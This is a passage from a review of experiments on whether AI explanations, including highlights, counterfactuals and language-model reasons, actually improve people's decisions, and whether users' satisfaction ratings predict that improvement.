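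More specific questions worked a little better. When the researchers asked what information had helped most, people in the SHAP group gave mixed answers, while most people in the other three groups named the highlights. The SHAP group also agreed most strongly that there were too many highlights. These answers would have raised doubts about SHAP but not about BERTSum, whose users were slower and less accurate than the baseline group.

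The harmful highlights were harmful because they didn't clearly mark the text that set the correct article apart from the others. For example, one summary described a volcanic eruption in Chile, and only the correct article mentioned that rivers had risen. Both of the researchers' own methods clearly marked that passage, but SHAP and BERTSum didn't.

### Empty reasons and satisfied users

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but add no information. Its 189 participants chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the public pension. Someone who claims later gets larger monthly payments but for fewer years.

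Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age to file after each answer. One group of 63 people saw only this. A second group also read a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group read a reason they could reuse in other scenarios, for example that this person will live long and should therefore file late to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

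In the test, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 years after placebic ones and 2.87 years after none. The error was significantly smaller after useful explanations than after placebic ones. Compared with no explanation, useful explanations significantly raised the bonus but did not significantly reduce the error in years. The two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so this rating could not have identified the better explanation. People rated the useful explanations somewhat higher for helping them understand. That difference wasn't significant, but a larger experiment might find one that is.

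The claim about people had more support. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). Satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to error (−0.07).

Shymanski and colleagues infer that participants' ratings followed their own success, whatever explanation they had received. The order of events supports this, because participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer and filled in the survey at the end. One survey statement was that the practice had prepared them well for the test, and people who had just lost their bonus were unlikely to agree. The correlations therefore don't show that ratings collected before the test would have predicted the results.

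Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tested a rating much closer to the skill in question. They had 200 people predict whether a simple program would label comments about restaurants as positive or negative, and asked how predictable the program felt. Some saw the program's word scores as a heatmap, some saw them as bar charts, and some saw no explanation. The program felt more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, but people predicted it no better. They also trusted it less with heatmaps, so a designer would choose a different format depending on whether she asked about predictability or trust. When the researchers made the program more random, people's predictions got worse, but they still found it just as predictable.

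Across people, the simple correlation between how predictable they found the program and how many correct predictions they made was only 0.05. In a statistical model that held trust and other factors constant, people who found the program more predictable made more correct predictions, while people who trusted it more made fewer. This result needs caution because felt predictability and trust usually rose together, and the model had to separate their effects.

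### Loan decisions before and after an explanation

The explanation people like most may even be the least useful. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 179 people decide on four loan applications based on records from a Dutch lender. The AI was wrong about two of them. Participants saw its prediction and decided, then saw an explanation and decided again. Each person saw only one style of explanation, either scores for the most important features, a rule or a counterfactual. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 96% accurate and the others that it was 63% accurate.

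After seeing counterfactuals, people made an average of 0.31 more correct decisions out of four. The gains for feature scores and rules, about 0.20 and 0.05, were not significant. But people were least satisfied with counterfactuals. Those who thought the AI very accurate rated them 3.41 out of 5, and the rest rated them 3.19. The same two groups rated rules 3.80 and 3.61.

Average final scores were almost the same for all three types of explanation, so this reversal is less clear than it looks. Averaged over the two accuracy labels, people ended with 2.38 correct decisions after counterfactuals, 2.38 after rules and 2.33 after feature scores. Counterfactuals produced the largest gain partly because one group started low. People in that group believed the AI was 96% accurate, and they got only 1.70 decisions right before seeing counterfactuals. They finished on 1.85, the lowest final score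 of any group. The highest was 2.84, among people who saw counterfactuals and believed the AI was 63% accurate.

A rough comparison based on the published figures puts the gain from counterfactuals about 1.7 standard errors above the gain from rules, a little short of the usual threshold of two for significance. Nobody decided twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The experiment is decent evidence that satisfaction ratings failed to identify a better style of explanation, but weak evidence that people dislike explanations that help them.

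*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a milder mismatch. On one of its tasks, people found the AI's predicted probability significantly clearer than its explanations, but neither reliably improved accuracy beyond the AI's prediction alone.

### Directions to a hidden treasure

People gave the better explanations higher ratings in a navigation experiment. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to look at 24 maps of a simple dungeon and write a message for each one to guide a partner to a hidden treasure. The writers saw the whole map, but the partner would see only the area nearby.

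This produced 1,200 messages, and the researchers used a language model to choose which ones to test. The model turned each message into a simple program for a simulated explorer. A message scored well if the explorer usually reached the treasure, took a short route and rarely needed the model to interpret the message again. For each map, the researchers picked one message with a good score, one with a medium score and one with a bad score.

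A new group of 50 people rated how helpful these messages were. Another 50 searched for the treasure with no message, and 150 searched with one message per map. The researchers preregistered their prediction that both the ratings and the routes would follow the model's ranking.

Helpfulness ratings rose by about 18 points with each step in message quality, from bad to medium to good. Messages shortened the route by nearly eight moves on average, and each step up in quality went with a further reduction of between three and four moves. If the three levels of quality count as styles, the claim about styles was true. The experiment couldn't test the claim about people, because the people who rated the messages weren't the ones who used them.

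The content of the messages helps explain the agreement. People who received instructions on how to move reached the treasure in about 25 moves, while those who didn't took about 34. Raters also favored instructions, giving an average of 25 points to messages with only the treasure's location, 62 to those with only instructions and 64 to those with both.

### Why ratings worked for directions

One likely reason is that people could use the messages directly, since following good directions leads to the treasure. But someone who learns why an AI rejected a loan still has to work out whether the rejection was right.

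This can't be the whole reason, because the useful pension explanations and the highlights that matched the summary also gave people something to act on. Both improved performance, but people's answers to general questions about satisfaction and helpfulness didn't reflect the improvement. Usable information may explain why an explanation helps people, but not why they notice that it helps.

The people who rated the directions had an advantage because they saw the whole map and could trace where each message led. They could also compare three messages for the same map. Participants in the document-matching experiment saw one kind of highlight and had to judge it without knowing which article was correct. Comparison alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tried both styles of explanation while making decisions about plates of food, and they preferred the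 one with which they caught fewer errors. Being able to check an explanation against the right answer may matter more.

Zhou and colleagues also chose messages that their model expected to differ in quality, which made the differences easier to notice. These possible causes remain conjectures, because no experiment here varied them one at a time. A researcher could test the idea about checking by repeating the document-matching task and showing some participants the correct article before they rate the highlights.

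The result may not carry over to AI recommendations. People wrote the directions, and those who followed them had no AI answer to accept or reject, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance. That is where ratings are most likely to mislead.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

People may call an explanation helpful because it convinced them. If so, the rating mainly measures whether they agreed with the AI. Ratings can then seem to predict how well people decide in individual cases, even when they are useless for catching the AI's errors.

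The earlier lender accepts 72 of the AI's 80 correct recommendations and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. If she calls an explanation helpful whenever she accepts the recommendation, she is right on 72 of the 86 "helpful" cases (84%) and 6 of the other 14 (43%). Her ratings seem to predict good decisions, but only because the AI is usually right. If the AI were right half the time and she accepted the same shares of correct and wrong recommendations, she would be right on 56% of the "helpful" cases and 75% of the others. A fair test of whether ratings predict good decisions from case to case has to analyze the AI's correct and wrong recommendations separately.

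*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) looked at wrong answers separately. People who found a language model's reasoning helpful tended to believe its answer, and the more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) describes a similar effect among people who classified news articles with an AI's help. Their confidence rose even when the AI's label differed from the reference label.

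### What ratings can still tell a designer

Ratings might still predict whether people will use a system. Schuff and colleagues defend subjective measures partly by analogy with teaching. In an experiment they cite, students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less, which could put them off the better method. They also cite a meta-analysis of software usability, in which preference and performance agreed overall but sometimes led to opposite conclusions.

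The evidence on AI explanations is limited. None of the experiments above followed people to see whether they kept using the system. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who evaluated a scheduling tool welcomed its explanations, and four of them linked explanations to being more willing to act on the AI's advice. Eye tracking confirmed that participants looked at the explanations, but they accepted no more of the advice than they did without explanations and were no more confident in their decisions.

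People can also be wrong about what makes them want an AI's help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no relationship with their 750 choices. The effort of writing the email mattered most. A rule based on the stated priorities predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on behaviour and 58.9% for one that weighted all four factors equally. The differences are small and the study wasn't about explanations, but the results suggest that designers who want to know what people will use should observe their choices instead of relying on their stated priorities.

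Ratings are more useful for finding faults that can't be identified from accuracy scores, such as the complaint about too many SHAP highlights. They can also be used to choose between explanations that lead to equally good decisions. In the loan experiment, final decisions were about equally accurate with all three styles, so if a larger experiment confirmed this, a lender could reasonably choose rules because people liked them best.

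## Whether explanations help a person and an AI beat either one alone

An explanation can improve people's decisions and still leave those decisions less accurate than the AI's. Bansal and colleagues noticed this in earlier experiments that compared people, an AI and the two together. Lai and Tan asked participants to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked participants to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate apartment prices.

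| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Income | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Apartment prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In all three experiments, the team did better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues listed eight such results and found none in which the team beat both. They credit the explanations with the teams' gains over people working alone, but this overstates the effect of explanations in at least two cases. Explanations did not raise accuracy in the income experiment, and people who could see the formula for apartment prices did no better than people who saw only the price.

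In the hotel review task, a team can gain a lot without any skill at catching errors. Someone who accepted 83% of the AI's recommendations at random would also score about 74.6%. Zhang and colleagues re-examined Lai and Tan's results and found that the explanations had made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When an AI is right 87% of the time, accepting more of its answers is enough to raise accuracy.

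A team that scores below the AI may still be worth having. If the law requires a person to decide, a rise from 51% to 75% is a large improvement. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that complementary performance is a relative standard. Two poor decision-makers can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and it ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort spent on it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns against judging teams by accuracy alone when fairness also matters. Complementary performance is still a natural test of explanations, because they are supposed to help people catch the AI's errors.

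### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had left little room for a person and an AI together to beat either one alone. A person can improve on an AI only in cases that the AI gets wrong and the person can get right. If each is right 84% of the time and their errors are unrelated, such cases make up 0.16 × 0.84, or about 13% of the total. If the AI is much better than the person, it may be right in nearly every case where the person is right, and the share falls towards zero.

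They therefore measured how well people did unaided and then picked questions on which the AI would do about as well. One group of participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and another did the same for 50 book reviews. In pilot tests, unaided people had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews, and the AI scored 84% on both. A third group answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Unaided people had scored 67% on these, and the AI scored 65%.

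Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which served as the baseline. The remaining groups saw this information with one of three kinds of explanation:

- Explaining one answer: for a review, LIME highlighted the words that most favoured the AI's label.
- Explaining two answers: the highlights also marked, in a second colour, the words that favoured the opposite label.
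- Adaptive explanation: the AI's label always got highlights, but the opposite label got them only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold.

Bansal and colleagues designed the adaptive version after a pilot test with beer reviews. Explaining two answers had helped when the AI was wrong, and explaining one had helped when it was right, so they tried to explain two only when the AI was likely to be wrong.

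The researchers recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk, with about 100 in each condition. Participants learned after every answer whether it was correct. For the reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if above 95%. Copying the AI would have given them a score of 84%, below both bonus thresholds. The incentive to beat the AI was weaker for the law-school questions, because the bonuses there started at 30%, 50% and 85%, and copying the AI was enough to earn the middle one.

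### Complementary performance without help from explanations

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. People with this help outscored both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, a result called complementary performance. Seeing the recommendation and confidence raised people's accuracy by a relative 2.2% on the book reviews and a relative 20.1% on the law-school questions.

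Explanations did not add to this gain. People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer scored 88% on the beer reviews, which was not significantly different from 89%. The corresponding differences on the other two tasks were not significant either. Explaining two answers did no better than explaining one, and adaptive explanations did no better than confidence alone.

Highlights had no detectable effect on beer reviews, though the experiment was large enough to easily detect an improvement as big as the one that the recommendation and confidence produced. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of highlights, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a loss of about 2.4 percentage points to a gain of about 0.6.

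Confidence was a strong baseline because people could use it to decide which of the AI's answers to check. The AI made one error on the 25 beer reviews it was most confident about and seven on the other 25. Someone who followed the AI on the first 25 and judged the rest herself, at the usual unaided accuracy of 82%, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 right. That is 89%, the same as the average participant with the AI. This calculation assumes that the reviews the AI was less confident about were no harder for people than the rest. Participants also had to find a sensible confidence threshold for themselves. Some did, and the beer participants who described using a threshold put it at 83% on average.

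Other experiments also found that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone, without relying on explanations. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AIs that were each correct 66% of the time. The better an AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, the more often the person and AI together beat either one alone, and the larger their lead. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's recommendations did about 10% better than people or the model alone, whichever did better.

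### More agreement, right or wrong

On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

These changes can easily cancel out. With the beer AI, which was right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on its correct recommendations offsets a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. With the law-school AI, which was right 65% of the time, the same gain offsets a loss of just under two points.

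Participants' own accounts are consistent with this. Bansal and colleagues classified 409 descriptions of how people had used the AI. In these, 138 people mentioned using the explanations and 29 said the highlights helped them skim, but only 17 described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

The exception was book reviews, where people who saw the AI's wrong answers explained did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to people. Participants saw the AI fail on easy reviews, learned from the feedback that they had been right, and began to discount its advice. One participant gave up on the AI after following it to two incorrect answers. In the sampled descriptions, 30% of the book participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% of the beer participants and 11% of those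 who answered law-school questions.

The same circumstances would explain why the AI helped less with books. People struggled with few of the book reviews that the AI got right, so it had few chances to help. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and two of the paper's statements about it are hard to reconcile. The paper reports in one place that most people correctly judged the book reviews the AI got wrong, and in another that the AI's errors were more strongly correlated with people's errors on books than on the other tasks.

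Adaptive explanations partly did what the researchers intended. When the AI was unsure, people who saw the case for both answers agreed with it less often than people who saw only the case for its own answer. This didn't necessarily improve their decisions, because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews about which it was least confident. Someone who rejected those recommendations at random would be correct only 28% of the time. To benefit from doubting the AI, people also had to judge the review correctly, and the highlights may not have helped them do that.

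### Income and reoffending

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested explanations in the form of rules. Each rule listed a few facts about a person that almost always determined the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were. Half of the 300 participants used census records to predict whether someone had a high income. The other half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, using the records behind COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's prediction and 50 saw the prediction with a rule. Everyone practised on ten cases, judged 50 more and learned the correct answer each time.

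The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Its prediction significantly improved people's accuracy on income, but adding the rule did not significantly improve it further. On reoffending, where people working alone already scored 63.7%, neither the prediction nor the rule made a significant difference. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but the rules did not improve that ability.

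Only 14 of the 200 people who worked with the AI were more accurate than it was. Ten of them had seen the prediction alone and four had also seen a rule. That gap is small enough to be chance, and some of the 14 were probably lucky, since a person's score on 50 cases can easily vary by six or seven points without any change in skill. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which used similar tasks, found that 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than it was. The share was similar with neutral written explanations and lower with ones designed to persuade.

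### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people did well by relying on themselves when the AI was unsure, but this strategy failed in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment. Their 72 participants first made a prediction. They then either saw information from the AI and chose whose answer to keep, or decided whether to hand the case over without seeing the AI's answer. Some also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right on similar people. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from each level of confidence, so the AI was often unsure.

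Participants who saw the AI's confidence adopted its answer much more often when that confidence was above 80%, whereas those who did not see it trusted the AI about equally at every confidence level. Yet seeing the confidence did not improve their final accuracy. People were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, including the lowest, so their own judgment was no better even when they rightly distrusted the AI. When the AI was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already.

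A second experiment replaced the AI's confidence with SHAP scores, shown as bars indicating how each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues hoped that the bars would show mixed evidence when the AI was unsure, so that people would rely on it less. But people who saw the bars adopted the AI's answer at about the same rate whatever its confidence, and were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. This is weak evidence because the group that saw the bars and the two comparison groups had nine people each, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

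The researchers had also tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI. They trained a version of it without marital status, the most informative fact, and told these participants that they had information the AI lacked. This made little difference. The reduced AI was still right on 83% of ordinary cases, compared with 84% for the full one, so marital status can't have helped much when someone already had the other facts.

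A person and an AI working together beat the AI alone only if they correct its errors more often than they reject its good advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) adds a second condition to this familiar one. To beat the person as well, the team must be right more often than wrong when it sides with the AI in a disagreement. This assumes that the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree.

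They checked these conditions in data from seven experiments in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The teams beat both partners in the three experiments where the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors by three to 11 percentage points. This fits Bansal and colleagues' reason for matching accuracy, but there were only seven experiments, and they differed in many other ways. They also don't show what explanations contributed.

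Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the four failures came mainly from people keeping their own wrong answers, rather than from what the paper calls a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. When doctors reading knee scans were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 202 times out of 223. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched only 46 times out of 284. They therefore lost more by keeping their own mistakes than they gained by rejecting the AI's. The other three failures show the same pattern in a milder form.

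### Easy tasks, untrained people and poor explanations

Explanations did not improve accuracy on either the beer reviews or the law-school questions. The beer reviews may have been too easy for explanations to help, since judging whether a review is positive takes about 17 seconds and little thought. That doesn't account for the result on the law-school questions, which took about a minute each and which people often got wrong.

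The complaint about participants is stronger. An expert might recognize that a highlighted symptom is irrelevant, while a crowd worker has no basis for questioning it. Bansal and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to fields such as medical diagnosis. They chose tasks that need only common sense, so crowd workers were competent at them, but people can be competent at a task without knowing anything the AI doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' participants had even less to contribute, since they were unfamiliar with the task and learned the statistics of income from the same data as the AI.

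In the pilot test, highlights that seemed unrelated to the AI's answers confused some participants. For the main experiment, Bansal and colleagues used a stronger model and added explanations by a human expert. For each review, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase in favour of each label. The law-school questions had only human explanations, because the researchers found no program that could write reasonable ones. They shortened the preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to two sentences at most, and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers.

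More participants called the AI's assistance useful when they saw adaptive, expert-written explanations than when they saw only its confidence: 70% versus 57% for beer reviews, 65% versus 49% for book reviews, and 63% versus 45% for law-school questions. But the expert-written explanations did not significantly improve participants' accuracy over confidence alone or, on the reviews, over adaptive explanations that the AI generated.

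This rules out clumsiness as the only reason the explanations failed, but they may still have failed because they were uninformative. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it by someone who knew the answer was wrong and had tried to make it sound right. Such an argument gives the reader fewer clues to the error than an honest account of faulty reasoning might. Bansal and colleagues similarly want explanations that help people judge when the AI's reasoning is sound, rather than the most convincing ones possible.

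### Two experiments in which explanations helped

The clearest recent success came from an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which used the same kind of question. Eighty university students answered ten law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was right on six. One group saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw the AI's probability for each option, an expert-written reason from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, or a reason written by the language model that had chosen the answer.

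| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert-written reason | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's reason | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who read the model's reasons scored well above the AI's 60%, and no other group reached 60%. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't strictly establish complementary performance. But people who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and they probably wouldn't have scored more than 72.5% without the AI.

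The model's reasons also made people more accurate both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, without the trade-off that Bansal and colleagues had found. Of the 24-point gain over showing the answer alone, 16 points came from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers and eight from correcting more of its errors.

This was possible partly because the AI was only modestly accurate. If people had responded the same way to an AI that was right more than about 81% of the time, they would have done worse than the AI. The baseline was also weak, since people who saw only the AI's answers rejected more than a third of the correct ones.

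It is less certain why the model's reasons worked better than the expert's. The researchers point out that written reasons suit a verbal problem, because readers can compare each step with the text. That may be why they did not help on visual puzzles, where readers had to translate words back into shapes. On those puzzles, people scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, with no significant differences between the kinds of help. In a smaller experiment that showed the AI's answer before its explanation, the explanation raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

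The model's reasons and the expert's were both in words, so the verbal format can't explain the gap between them. Perhaps the model's reasons exposed the fault when the model was wrong, while the expert's reasons hid it, but the experiment didn't test this. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one is probably a copying mistake. The experiment needs to be repeated with more people and a group that works alone.

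In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to design an explanation around what people don't know. Ordinary SHAP scores include facts that the person has already taken into account. Their version is designed to highlight facts through which the AI's prediction adds something to people's own judgments.

In a preregistered experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and the quality of its materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales, so people could hardly interpret them. One AI used all six facts, and another, equally accurate, used only the four that people understood.

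With the AI that used all six, its prediction alone reduced people's average error by 6.0 percentage points. Adding SHAP scores made almost no difference (5.9 points), but adding the new highlights as well raised the reduction to 6.9 points. With the other AI, which had no such extra information, the highlights seemed to do harm. The reduction was 5.3 points with them and 6.3 with the prediction alone.

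These are gains over people's unaided estimates. Guo and colleagues did not test whether people with the highlights beat the AI, so this isn't evidence of complementary performance. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools many experiments, also associates explanations with larger gains over the person alone, but it associates beating both the person and the AI with dividing the work between them. Guo and colleagues also built the AI's advantage into the task by disguising the two facts. In other settings, a designer would first need a record of users' unaided decisions on the same task to find out what information the AI has that they lack.

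## Explanations written by language models

A language model can justify its answer in sentences, some of which a reader can check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed people a GPT-4o response that wrongly stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, so readers could divide the two and see that the share is about half. But fluent text can make a wrong answer convincing. Highlighted words had often made people agree with an AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and written reasons could correct or strengthen that tendency.

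Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the details that support an answer. These details may not describe how the model reached the answer, but nine of the 16 people the researchers interviewed thought at least some of ChatGPT's explanations described this fairly faithfully.

### Reasons, sources or both

In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions about little-known facts with help from an AI that was right on half of them. The researchers prepared its responses with GPT-4o and varied whether the answer came with a paragraph of reasons, three links to sources, both or neither. People could open the links but not search the web. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer.

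| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Justification rating when right | Justification rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 21.8% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Explanations made people follow the AI's answers more often, whether right or wrong, while sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often. People's accuracy was very low when the AI was wrong, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible.

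Whether it is best to show people sources, an explanation, or both depends on how often the AI is right. When it was right 50% of the time, sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, 52.6%, compared with 47.7% for an explanation alone. If people responded in the same way to a better AI, adding an explanation to the sources would raise overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would score 74% with both and 69% with sources alone, although they would also accept more of the AI's errors with both.

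Most people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. In the interviews, where people did similar tasks while thinking aloud, they checked sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% online. This difference is consistent with Buçinca and colleagues' suspicion about the think-aloud method.

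Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, as the one about Brazil did. People were right 30% of the time after reading these and 17% after reading consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped, though those three questions may also have been easier. Still, people accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time, even though the same paragraph contained evidence against it. The researchers got these explanations by asking GPT-4o to defend a wrong answer, and explanations it writes when it is actually mistaken might read differently.

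### Longer explanations and stated uncertainty

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the explanations. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o-mini and estimated the probability that each was right. With ordinary explanations, participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

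The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

People gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was right when the response began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that would use such wording only when the model's internal probability was low, by keeping only the responses that fitted this rule. People's estimates then separated right answers from wrong ones better, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because they knew too little to use the warning. When they rejected an answer from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, their own answer was right 33% of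 the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Numerical probabilities also had mixed results in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 38% of the AI's errors, compared with 16% for people who read reasons written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference just short of statistical significance. On the law-school questions, probabilities helped less than reasons. The paper notes that ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers there, which would have made the numbers a poor warning of errors.

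In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations written by GPT-4o all failed to change people's accuracy significantly compared with showing its prediction alone. The 320 participants predicted someone's income or whether a student would pass a course, and GPT-4o was right between two thirds and three quarters of the time. There was evidence that the explanations made people rely more on its predictions, both right and wrong. Participants could already see the relevant facts in a table, so the explanations added little beyond arguing for the prediction.

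### Arguments for both sides

An early experiment with a chatbot found that people's accuracy depended heavily on whether its explanations were right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to check 20 claims each, such as that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly. The next table gives people's accuracy on the claims GPT-3.5 judged correctly and on those it misjudged.

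| Shown with the claim | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, people with explanations were less accurate than people with no help.

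Showing people arguments for both sides removed most of that harm. Compared with people who read the one-sided explanation, they were 21 points more accurate on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong but 14 points less accurate on those it got right. Since GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, showing both arguments would have lowered overall accuracy by about six points. No group saw GPT-3.5's verdict alone, and people who read both arguments never saw it, so they may have caught more errors simply because they had no verdict to follow.

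*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* included such a group and showed the AI's answer throughout. Each group had 25 participants, who judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were right. One group read the model's full reasoning, the text it generates before answering. Other models wrote the summaries of this reasoning and the arguments about the answer.

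| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgment. However, its figures suggest that reasoning helped too. People who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Those who read summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as did those who read two-sided arguments.

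Few of these differences are reliable. Two-sided arguments had a seven-point advantage on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of those, so the advantage is about one standard error. The gains of 14 or 15 points on right answers are a little over two standard errors, even assuming that all judgments are independent.

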